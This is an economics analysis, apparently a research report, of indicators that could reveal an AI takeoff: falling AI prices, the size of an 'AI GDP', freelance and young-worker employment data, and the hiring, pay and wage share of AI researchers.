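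Several differences in method could explain the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI measures the cost of an answer directly, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a great many of them. Korinek and McKelvey look for the cheapest token and apply one average correction to every tier. The choice of tests also matters. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games.

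The age of a performance level matters even more. The cost of reaching a new level falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early fall is faster because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up. An index that gives more weight to new levels will fall faster. Costs can fall faster still in individual cases. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall, equivalent to more than 80-fold a year.

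Other studies find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

Zhu's main estimate is a fall of only 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. It comes from a regression on the list prices of about 500 models:

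log price = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effect measures how much more or less a model of the same capability costs in a given month. This method follows the whole market instead of only the cheapest models, and it gives a model that hardly anyone buys as much weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu finds that prices fell about 7-fold a year without weights and 21-fold when each model counts in proportion to the tokens customers bought. But this doesn't fully reconcile the estimates, because even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability level fell by only 37% to 57% a year in the full data, depending on the level.

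| Source | What the estimate follows | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest token in each tier, corrected for longer answers | 16-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score on five tests | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given test score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | All listed models, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | The same models from month to month | 1.1-fold |

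All but the last of these depend on test scores, which may be too high if models saw the questions during training. Zhu flagged six of the ten tests that anchor the capability scale as possibly affected. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the distances between them. This cut the annual fall in price from 59% to 32% when Zhu took the capability scores at face value. An observer should therefore pick one series and watch for changes in its pace, and not treat a change that comes from switching methods as news.

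Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the 13-fold fall by 1.49 leaves a fall of nearly 9-fold, which must come from better models, more efficient ways to run them and changes in profit margins. Chips may explain somewhat more than this, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when memory and communication between chips are included, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

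### From prices to the size of the AI economy

Korinek and McKelvey use their price index to estimate how much AI the United States produces. They start with the electricity that AI data centres use, work out how many hours of each type of chip it could power, and multiply by the rent for each chip. This gives spending on AI compute of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, which is growth of about 2.4-fold a year. They hold the rent for each type of chip constant, but rents fell over much of this period, so spending probably grew somewhat more slowly.

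Output is spending divided by price, so for AI that serves customers

growth in output = growth in spending × fall in price = 2.45 × 15.9 ≈ 39

Americans therefore got about 39 times as much AI output in 2024 as in 2023, and output grew by nearly the same factor in 2025. Most of the 39-fold increase comes from the price index, which fell 16-fold. If the index had fallen by Zhu's 40% a year instead, output would have grown only about fourfold.

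The calculation assumes that AI companies' margins on serving customers stayed the same. If margins rose, as Anthropic's did by the first half of 2026, customers spent more for each dollar of compute, and output grew faster than estimated.

Compute for research needs a different price index, based on the usual near-tripling of software efficiency each year. The chips' total computing power also roughly tripled, so the combined growth is about ninefold. With compute split equally between research and customers, averaging this with the 39-fold growth for customers gives Korinek and McKelvey's overall figure of 24-fold, an increase of about 2,300%. If the whole industry used only 30% of its compute for customers, roughly as Anthropic does, the average would be 18-fold.

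Their final step is to calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory stands on an island that trades with the human economy. The island's GDP is the AI services it sells plus the new models it builds, minus the electricity and human labour it imports. In billions of dollars for 2025,

164 (services) + 110 (models) − 12 (electricity) − 11 (labour) ≈ 251

The services figure is the compute used for customers plus a 50% markup, and the labour figure is also a rough assumption. The total is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It grew about 145% a year in dollars and, adjusted for falling prices, about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. The adjusted total grew faster than AI output because the island's use of electricity and labour rose more slowly than its production.

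### What the growth is worth

Measured in 2023 prices, real AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the American economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure measures quantity and is a very poor guide to what the AI was worth. As an upper limit, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the gains would have added about 4 percentage points to American growth in 2025 if they had passed fully into final goods. Measured growth that year was about 2%.

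The largest doubt is whether better test scores make AI proportionately more useful. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. Customers often don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues find that people mostly use much weaker models for translation and role-play, while programmers choose models close to the frontier. Open models, which anyone may download and run, cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens. Buyers evidently care about qualities the tests don't measure, and an index of the cheapest models tracks prices that most buyers don't pay.

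Customers' choices are also evidence that the improvement has real value. The best performance available in 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. They could have kept the old quality and saved nearly all their money, but they bought better models instead. This doesn't show that the extra capability was worth 16 times more to them each year.

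Semiconductors are the best precedent. For decades, the number and speed of chips rose enormously while their price for a given performance fell steeply. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so chips remained a modest and fairly stable share of GDP, and economic growth never became explosive. Economists also found that official statistics had understated the fall in chip prices, but correcting the error did not reveal a hidden boom in the wider economy. Even a drop of 20–30% a year is exceptional in official price indices. AI prices have fallen much faster than chip prices did, but a faster fall is not by itself a sign of explosive growth.

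Korinek and McKelvey reply that AI may differ from chips in its relation to human work. A faster computer helped an engineer, but the engineer still had to do the engineering, so the number of people and the hours they had limited the gains. AI could eventually do the engineer's job. The model in Bontadini and colleagues shows why this matters:

income from AI ÷ wages ∝ (wage ÷ price of AI)^(σ − 1)

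where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If wages stay the same and the price of AI falls 16-fold, AI's income relative to wages rises fourfold when σ is 1.5. It does not change when σ is 1, and it falls to a quarter when σ is 0.5.

The evidence so far does not settle which case applies. Demirer and colleagues estimate from day-to-day price changes that demand has a price elasticity just above one, so a lower price raises total spending only slightly. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 16-fold fall in price would raise spending by about a third, far less than the growth that Korinek and McKelvey found. Better models and new uses must account for most of the rest. But the elasticity is a short-run estimate, and businesses may replace far more work once they have reorganised around AI. Bontadini and colleagues find signs that most businesses have not yet made the necessary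 investments. They also warn that weak links may keep the gain in output small.

### Which change would be a sign of takeoff

Falling prices are normal for AI. Roodman and Bye find rough evidence that prices have been falling at the present pace since November 2021, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to all customers. A takeoff could break that trend in either direction, depending on which part of the economy it had reached.

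If AI research were speeding itself up, prices should fall faster, because most of the decline comes from better software. Doubling the usual pace would turn a 13-fold annual fall into a 169-fold one (13 × 13), or about 72% a quarter instead of 47%. A fall that fast, lasting a year, would be strong evidence of such a speedup, unless chips had suddenly become cheaper or companies had started selling at a loss. The comparison should use performance levels of the same age. Prices for newly reached levels already fall by 66% a quarter, so a run of new releases could raise the average rate of decline without any change in the underlying pace. If a company used its best models only for its own research, this sign would appear late or not at all.

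Korinek and McKelvey suggest that the price might instead stop falling if AI were starting to transform the wider economy, because buyers would be comparing it with wages. Sellers would have no reason to keep cutting prices if buyers wanted more AI than the available chips could supply. If prices had stopped falling at the end of 2025 while output grew another 39-fold, sales of AI services would have risen in a year from $164 billion to about $6.4 trillion, a fifth of American GDP. Buyers could hardly adjust their budgets that quickly, so the real change would probably be smaller and slower.

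A flat price could also have causes other than a takeoff. If software had stopped improving, AI output would also grow more slowly. If one company had gained enough market power to keep its prices high, its profit margins would rise, but chip rents might not. A flat price points to a takeoff when output is also growing rapidly, chip rents are rising steeply and customers are using AI in place of paid work.

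Prices in 2026 do not show a clear break in either direction. Zhu finds no fall from January to July, with a range from a 17% decline to a 32% increase. A 13-fold annual pace would have produced a fall of nearly 80% over the same period. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, finds that prices fell about 30-fold over the past year and that the decline is accelerating. Zhu averages the list prices of all models, whereas CatalystNeuro tracks the cost of completing a task at each level of capability. Buyers who need only a fixed level of performance can apparently still get it for much less each year, so the flat average is not a sign that AI prices have begun to follow wages.

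## Reading the price of human cognitive work

When AI can do a paid task as well as a person and more cheaply, the price people can charge for that task should fall. The price of human work therefore helps show whether AI is replacing people, which AI companies' sales and prices cannot show by themselves. It is a lagging sign because, after a new model appears, customers still have to learn that it is good enough, change how they buy and wait for existing contracts to end.

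### The price ceiling

A client who can get equally good work from AI has no reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost in total:

human price ≤ price of AI + cost of checking

The cost of checking includes the expected damage from errors the checker misses. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models firms that give a task to AI when the AI costs less than the worker. Checking, legal liability and the work of fitting AI into existing systems stop these firms from automating everything AI could technically do.

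Suppose a translator charges $1,200 for a product manual, or 24 hours at $50 an hour. AI can translate it for $1, but a reviewer needs six hours at the same rate to find and fix the occasional bad page, so no client needs to pay more than $301. If the price of AI then falls 16-fold, that ceiling drops by only 94 cents. If a more reliable model instead cuts the checking to one hour, the ceiling drops to about $51. Once AI is cheap, the price of human translation depends mostly on how much clients trust the AI. That price could stay flat for years while AI prices collapse, and then fall suddenly.

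The ceiling applies to the price of the job, not to the translator's hourly pay. A translator who uses the same AI can deliver the manual for about $300 and still earn $50 an hour. But each manual now takes a quarter of the time, so some translators will run out of work unless clients order many more manuals.

Clients can use the ceiling in bargaining without using AI. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One said that clients justified lower offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." Only three described price pressure directly, so the interviews are better evidence of how it works than of how common it is.

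### When AI does only part of the job

Now suppose that translating a company's website takes ten hours at $50 an hour. AI can do eight hours of drafting at almost no cost, but a person must still spend two hours adapting the site to local law and customs. At the same hourly pay, the price falls from $500 to $100, and companies have more websites translated. Total human work is then

human hours = s^(1 − ε) × w^(−ε)

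where s is the share of each job left to people, ε is the elasticity of demand for translated websites, and w is hourly pay. Hours and pay are both measured relative to their level before AI. With s = 0.2 and unchanged pay, human hours more than double if ε is 1.5, but fall by 55% if it is 0.5.

If translators keep working the same total hours, their hourly pay then rises to about $85 with the higher elasticity and falls to $10 with the lower one. Many translators would find other work long before their pay reached $10, so part of the effect of weak demand would be fewer translators.

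The price of the job falls in both cases, to $171 or $20, so cheaper translations do not prove that translators are worse off. To tell whether they are, an observer also needs data on hourly pay and hours worked.

Pay also depends on which part of the job AI takes over. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that an occupation may employ fewer people at higher wages if technology removes the tasks that need little expertise, but that wages may fall if it removes the expert tasks.

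### What to track

Freelance markets should respond first, because clients hire for one short job at a time and can reconsider before each one. The useful measures are the number of jobs, the hourly rate and the total paid for a job of fixed size. Contractors' day rates should follow as contracts lasting several months come up for renewal. Wages in exposed occupations, those with many tasks that AI could do or speed up, should move last because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

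Statistical agencies publish producer price indices, which track what firms charge. The most relevant are those for legal, translation, accounting and software services. They cover established firms that freelance data miss, but some track hourly fees. If a law firm uses AI to halve the hours it bills for a contract but keeps the same hourly fee, the client's bill halves and such an index stays flat. An observer should also adjust all of these series, from freelance rates to wages, for general inflation.

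### What freelance markets show

Several recent studies measure how freelancers have fared since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared demand for work that is easy to automate with demand for work that needs more manual effort, using 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared job categories by the share of tasks that a language model could complete in half the time or less.

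*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, compared posts that ask for AI skills or tools with other posts in the same category and month. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payment records from the expense-management company Ramp to study the buyers. Its sample consists of firms that bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

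| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu | Posts for easily automated writing and coding, relative to manual work | −21% within eight months |
| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu | Posts for image creation, after image generators appeared | −17% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Contracts per freelancer in the most exposed category (translation), relative to an unexposed one | −7.0% overall, −9.6% in the latest year |
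| Chin and colleagues | Fixed-price budgets, AI-related posts relative to others | +52% |
| Chin and colleagues | Hours worked per hourly contract, AI-related relative to others | +41% |
| Chin and colleagues | Posted hourly rates, AI-related posts relative to others | +1.5% |
| Stevens | Freelance platforms' share of firms' spending, late 2021 to late 2025 | From 0.66% to 0.14% |

The number of jobs has changed much more than the hourly rate. Siddiq and Zhang's estimate probably understates the fall in contracts, because they add one to each freelancer's count before taking logarithms, so that they can include counts of zero. For someone with two contracts a quarter, a 7% fall in the count plus one is a fall of about 10% in contracts.

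Siddiq and Zhang also find that clients in exposed categories now give less weight to education, experience and ratings, and more to price. They predict each freelancer's contracts from the freelancer's profile and posted rate, and measure how much each kind of information contributes to the prediction. The contribution of qualifications and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed category, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Much of the 7.8% fall follows automatically from the drop in contracts, so the rise for price is better evidence of a change in what clients value. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers, which lowers the average price paid even if no freelancer cuts their rate.

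Chin and colleagues' figures resemble the website example, in which AI does part of the work and demand for the rest grows. The extra demand lengthened projects instead of raising pay, perhaps because many freelancers could do the work. But clients who ask for AI skills may simply have bigger projects. The same study found that over two years, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, while the share of posts for video and animation rose by about a third.

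Stevens estimates that among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar cut from spending on freelance platforms came with three cents of extra spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among a less reliant group, it was 30 cents. This is consistent with the ceiling, since AI costs little and existing staff can check its work. The estimate doesn't show that AI did the same work for 3% of the price, because firms may have dropped projects or given them to employees, and the data leave out AI bought from Google and Microsoft.

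### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employees comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sort occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell 11% after ChatGPT's release, while employment in the other three grew 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

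This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while departures did not rise. Chen points out that a hiring freeze is harder to detect than layoffs or pay cuts, because it consists of jobs that firms never created. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to complete tasks outright. Where people use it more as a collaborator, employment is flat or rising.

Base pay has hardly moved. A simple average could hide a fall, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with better-paid staff, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Pay for stayers grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI at all ages, and starting pay for young hires showed no clear relation to exposure. But these figures exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed.

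The gap has kept widening, but no faster than before. It was 15% in July 2025, so it had grown by an average of 5.6 percentage points a year until then, and it has since grown at a rate of about 4.4 points a year. The October update of the *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly tracker that Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP, shows a similar pattern. Over the latest year, employment of men aged 22–25 fell 3.1% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew 1.1% in the least exposed, a difference of 4.2 points, compared with an average of 5.2 points a year since ChatGPT's release. For women the difference shrank much more, from 5.8 points to 1.8, because employment fell in the least exposed jobs too. If AI were replacing workers at an accelerating rate, these differences should be growing.

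Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment among workers of all ages grew 0.1% in highly exposed occupations in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

### Why researchers disagree

Some researchers doubt that AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and others pointed to over-hiring by technology firms, remote work and a job market with little hiring or firing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing employment growth among workers aged 22–25 in the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations.

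| Adjustment | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates appear to explain almost none of the decline, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on office jobs. Past over-hiring explains part of the decline from the pandemic peak. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs, relative to unexposed ones, rose 13 points above its earlier level by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30 points, which reversed the boom and left it 17 points below that earlier level. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations changes little.

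Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. If something unrelated to AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of that effect.

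The size of the gap also depends on the data. From 2022 to 2024 it was only 2.2 points in a large national survey, with a range from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain, but 13.2 points in the ADP data over a comparable period. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's population weights explain part of it.

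The results were much more positive in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), which linked Ramp's records of firms' AI spending to online career profiles for 21,559 American firms. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee expanded their workforce by about 10% over the following two years, compared with similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Their entry-level staff grew 12%. Adopters that spent less showed no clear change.

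Both results could be true. A firm that uses AI well may grow by taking customers from rivals, which then hire fewer people. Heavy adopters were also larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought AI, and comparing them with later adopters may not fully correct for those differences.

Kharazian and colleagues object that exposure scores give every firm in an occupation the same value, whether or not it uses AI. The scores also differ. Computer programmers, for example, rank in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10–13%. The choice of exposure score therefore matters less than whether a study compares occupations or firms.

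### How prices and wages mislead

The average price clients pay for freelance work can change even when list prices don't. Siddiq and Zhang find that freelancers rarely change their posted rates much. Suppose one translator charges $40 an hour and another $20, and clients divide their hours equally between them. If clients then give 80% of the hours to the cheaper translator, the average price paid falls from $30 to $24 with both list prices unchanged. Prices from completed contracts are therefore a better measure of what clients pay than advertised prices.

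Even data on completed contracts exclude clients who stop buying. More than half of the firms in Stevens's sample that had used freelance platforms in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Some would have stopped anyway, because firms often hire a freelancer for a single project, but any work they now do with AI no longer appears in the price data. Upwork (2026) reported the same effect in its second-quarter results. Total spending on the platform fell 4% over the year, to $966 million, but spending per active client rose 5% because other clients had left.

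The sample of workers changes too. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research in which freelancers responded to generative AI by bidding on fewer jobs, and some left their platform. If three translators charge $20, $30 and $40 and the cheapest leaves, the average rate rises from $30 to $35 although nobody has had a raise. Siddiq and Zhang's data similarly omit anyone who closed an account before March 2026. If those people lost the most work, the true fall in contracts is larger than the estimate.

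A change in the mix of jobs can also look like a price change or hide one. Posted hourly rates for AI-related work on Upwork are about 9% higher than for other work, but most of the difference disappears when Chin and colleagues compare jobs in the same category and month. Upwork's annual *Future Workforce Index* (2026) found that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%, which implies that total earnings rose by about 65%. Earnings per contract may have fallen because the price of the work fell or because the typical job became smaller.

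The best remedy is to ask every quarter for quotes on the same set of jobs, such as translating a contract of a given length into a given language. For each job, the observer should record the total price, the hours and whether a typical client would still hire a person.

### What would point to a takeoff

Ordinary automation usually affects one kind of work at a time. Translation software hurts translators, and image generators hurt illustrators. In a takeoff that had reached the wider economy, AI would improve at many tasks at once, so the prices of many unrelated services would fall within a short period. Prices would also fall for the work of senior people, whose judgement and experience are the hardest to replace.

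One possible test follows ten services with little in common, such as translation, bookkeeping, contract drafting, illustration and software testing. The warning would be that the price of a fixed job fell by at least 20% after inflation within a year in at least seven of them, and that people with long experience had fewer paid hours. If each service independently had a 10% chance of such a price fall in any given year, seven or more would coincide only about once in 100,000 years.

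A recession could also make many prices fall together, so the test needs a measure of total work done. Clients order fewer translations and contracts in a recession, whereas in a takeoff they would get more of them while paying for fewer human hours. The test could still miss a takeoff in which AI leaves a few essential tasks to people, because pay for those tasks might rise sharply, as it could for AI researchers.

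Most studies are badly suited to detecting a broad fall in demand for human cognitive work. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the usual design, which compares more exposed work with less exposed work before and after an AI tool appears. If AI reduced demand for both equally, the estimated effect would be zero. An observer should therefore track the levels of prices and hours in each service as well as the gaps between services.

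By late 2026 the pattern looks like ordinary automation. The losses are concentrated in a few services and among the youngest employees. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has grown by about 10% since ChatGPT's release. Upwork had classed only about a tenth of spending on its platform as more exposed to automation, but PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that this spending is shrinking faster than the company expected.

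Highly paid freelancers are a partial exception. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* describes an earlier study in which freelancers with higher past earnings lost more work and income after AI tools appeared. Top freelancers often do the same short tasks as beginners but do them better, and AI can narrow that difference in quality. Senior employees, by contrast, also manage people, deal with clients and take responsibility for decisions. The Stanford tracker already shows faint signs of the young workers' pattern among people up to age 34. If the pattern spread to workers in their forties and fifties, that would be stronger evidence of a broad change than a further decline among the youngest.

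## Reading the hiring and pay of AI researchers

If AI can do AI research, the companies that build it will know first and have the strongest reason to use it, so their own hiring should change before most other workers are affected. Hiring should change at about the same time as the capability of a company's internal models, which may be months before outsiders can test those models. By contrast, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, calls faster growth in measured capability a lagging sign, because nobody can observe it until a model is finished.

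It is harder to predict whether automation will raise or lower researchers' hiring and pay. AI that writes code makes each researcher more productive and so more valuable to employers, while AI that can do the whole job competes with researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation. Headcount could stay high or even rise as long as research still depends on something only people can do, such as choosing its direction. Hiring could therefore boom early in a takeoff and freeze later.

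### Why pay is a poor guide

A simple model has two inputs, compute for experiments (K) and research labour (L). Research output is

R = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If each input earns what it adds to research, then

spending on compute ÷ spending on wages ∝ (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

Suppose compute rises tenfold and the number of researchers stays the same. If σ is 2, the ratio of compute spending to wages rises about 3.2-fold. If σ is 0.5, that ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier level, because researchers are now the scarce input. But researchers' pay rises in both cases, since each has more compute to work with.

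Pay falls only if AI acts as extra researchers, in which case L is the number of people plus the number of AI systems that can each do one person's work. In the table, spending on compute and wages starts out equal, and the cost of running AI researchers counts as compute.

| Change | σ | Researchers' pay | Wages' share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | – | 50% |
| Ten times the compute for experiments | 2 | Rises 2.1-fold | 24% |
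| Ten times the compute for experiments | 0.5 | Rises 3.3-fold | 91% |
| Nine AI researchers for each person | 2 | Falls 34% | 8% |
| Nine AI researchers for each person | 0.5 | Falls 97% | 1% |
| Both changes together | Any | Does not change | 5% |

In the last row AI does nine tenths of the research labour, yet pay is unchanged. Pay also depends on how much a company values progress. If a better model became three times as valuable, pay in the fourth row would double instead of falling 34%. The share of research spending that goes to wages would not change, because the extra value raises the return on compute and on researchers equally. That share is therefore a better sign of automation than pay is.

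A falling wage share is still ambiguous, since the share also falls in the second row, where AI does no research. To separate the two cases, an observer has to know how much research compute goes to experiments and how much to running AI agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend tracking both the share of spending that goes to compute, which is the counterpart of the wage share, and how companies divide their compute.

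### Can compute replace researchers?

The elasticity matters for the takeoff as well as for pay, because if it is low, AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from the AI companies themselves. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

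ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and employees, σ, was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

A second version of the model gave the opposite answer. Researchers often need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, so Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the best models need 100 times as much of it, each such experiment costs ten times as much. The cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept increasing their spending on experiments relative to staff. The estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are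 useless without extra experiments.

Neither version is clearly right. If raw compute were the correct input, allowing for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. But the second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and they estimated many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

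The answer may also change as AI improves. Researchers can learn about large models from small experiments, and the second version assumes that they won't get better at it. An AI that could predict the result of a large training run from a much smaller one would ease the bottleneck.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a range from 0 to 0.83 and a central value of 0.61, which comes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy and not from research laboratories. That value also describes something slightly different, how well AI labour replaces human labour across research tasks, and leaves out the compute that experiments need. An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, which keeps the wage share constant however much compute a company buys.

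AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues list this division among the biggest unknowns that new data could resolve.

### Bidding, headcount and vacancies

The best-known sign from this labour market is the bidding for researchers in 2025. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman runs a rival company and may have exaggerated, but offers that large could make commercial sense without a takeoff. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72 billion, so a researcher who made what that money bought just 0.2% more useful would have been worth more than $100 million.

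The bidding therefore seems to match the cases in the second and third rows of the table, where extra compute makes good researchers more valuable. It also came too early to be a response to automated research, which still made up only 1% of the work at Anthropic in March 2026.

Very high pay for a few people could still become a useful sign. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that a widening gap between the best researchers and the rest may mean that AI tools make those who use them well much more productive. They propose measuring the gap by salaries or by the compute each researcher controls. On compute, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 of AI output a day at list prices, or over $1.75 million in a working year. If OpenAI's costs are similar to Anthropic's, at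 about 15 cents per dollar of sales, that output actually costs OpenAI around $260,000 a year. The list-price figure is the better measure when chips are scarce, because OpenAI could have sold the output to customers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that staff numbers have grown about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold a year across AI laboratories since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. At those rates, the workforce doubles about every ten months. This growth is hard to reconcile with AI that can already replace researchers, although some of the new employees sell products or look after customers. A useful count would exclude them and list each research team separately.

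Vacancies should change before headcount does, since a company can stop advertising jobs long before its staff shrinks. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which an observer can sort by seniority and type of work. Epoch AI also studied 1,604 postings at six Chinese AI companies and found that the companies followed noticeably different strategies, so it is more reliable to compare each company with its own past than with other companies.

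The mix of jobs may be more informative than the total. If AI learns to write code before it learns to choose experiments, vacancies for junior engineers should fall first, then those for people who run experiments, and finally those for senior researchers who set the direction. Senior pay could rise sharply in the meantime. A funding shortage would probably reduce all these vacancies at once.

### Compute against payroll

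Company accounts give a rough idea of the wage share. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Epoch AI, which used press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Staff | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,900 | 41% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 142 | 48 | 25% |
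| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 183 | 72 | 28% |

These staff costs cover everyone the company employs, so the true wage share of research spending is lower. Anthropic's figure also seems to include other expenses, since it equals total spending minus compute. Wages make up about 70% of spending in ordinary research and development, according to US National Science Foundation data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

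If the wage share falls faster than before and compute shifts from experiments to AI agents, that is a sign that AI is doing the research. A low wage share alone does not show this. On Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the share was already falling between 2014 and 2024, when AI contributed little to research and the companies were training larger models.

Anthropic's share has probably fallen since 2025, because in the first half of 2026 it spent money on research compute at nearly three times the 2025 rate. If its staff grew at the industry's usual pace, it almost doubled in the nine months between the midpoints of the two periods. Pay per person would then have had to rise by about half to keep the share at 41%.

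At OpenAI, compute has shifted towards AI agents. Help Net Security reports that the research organisation now logs 3.1 days of agent work for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June 2026 agents did less work than people. If a day of agent work achieved as much as a day of human work, OpenAI's research workforce would be four times the size of its staff. But these figures measure how long agents run, not what they achieve. Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own usage figures, which show agent use across the company growing about 22-fold in six months, do not by themselves measure research progress.

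### Can AI do the researchers' job?

Direct tests of AI's research ability help to interpret the hiring data. If AI cannot yet replace researchers, for example, a hiring freeze probably has another cause. The companies' own accounts are weak evidence because, as METR notes, companies tend to report successes.

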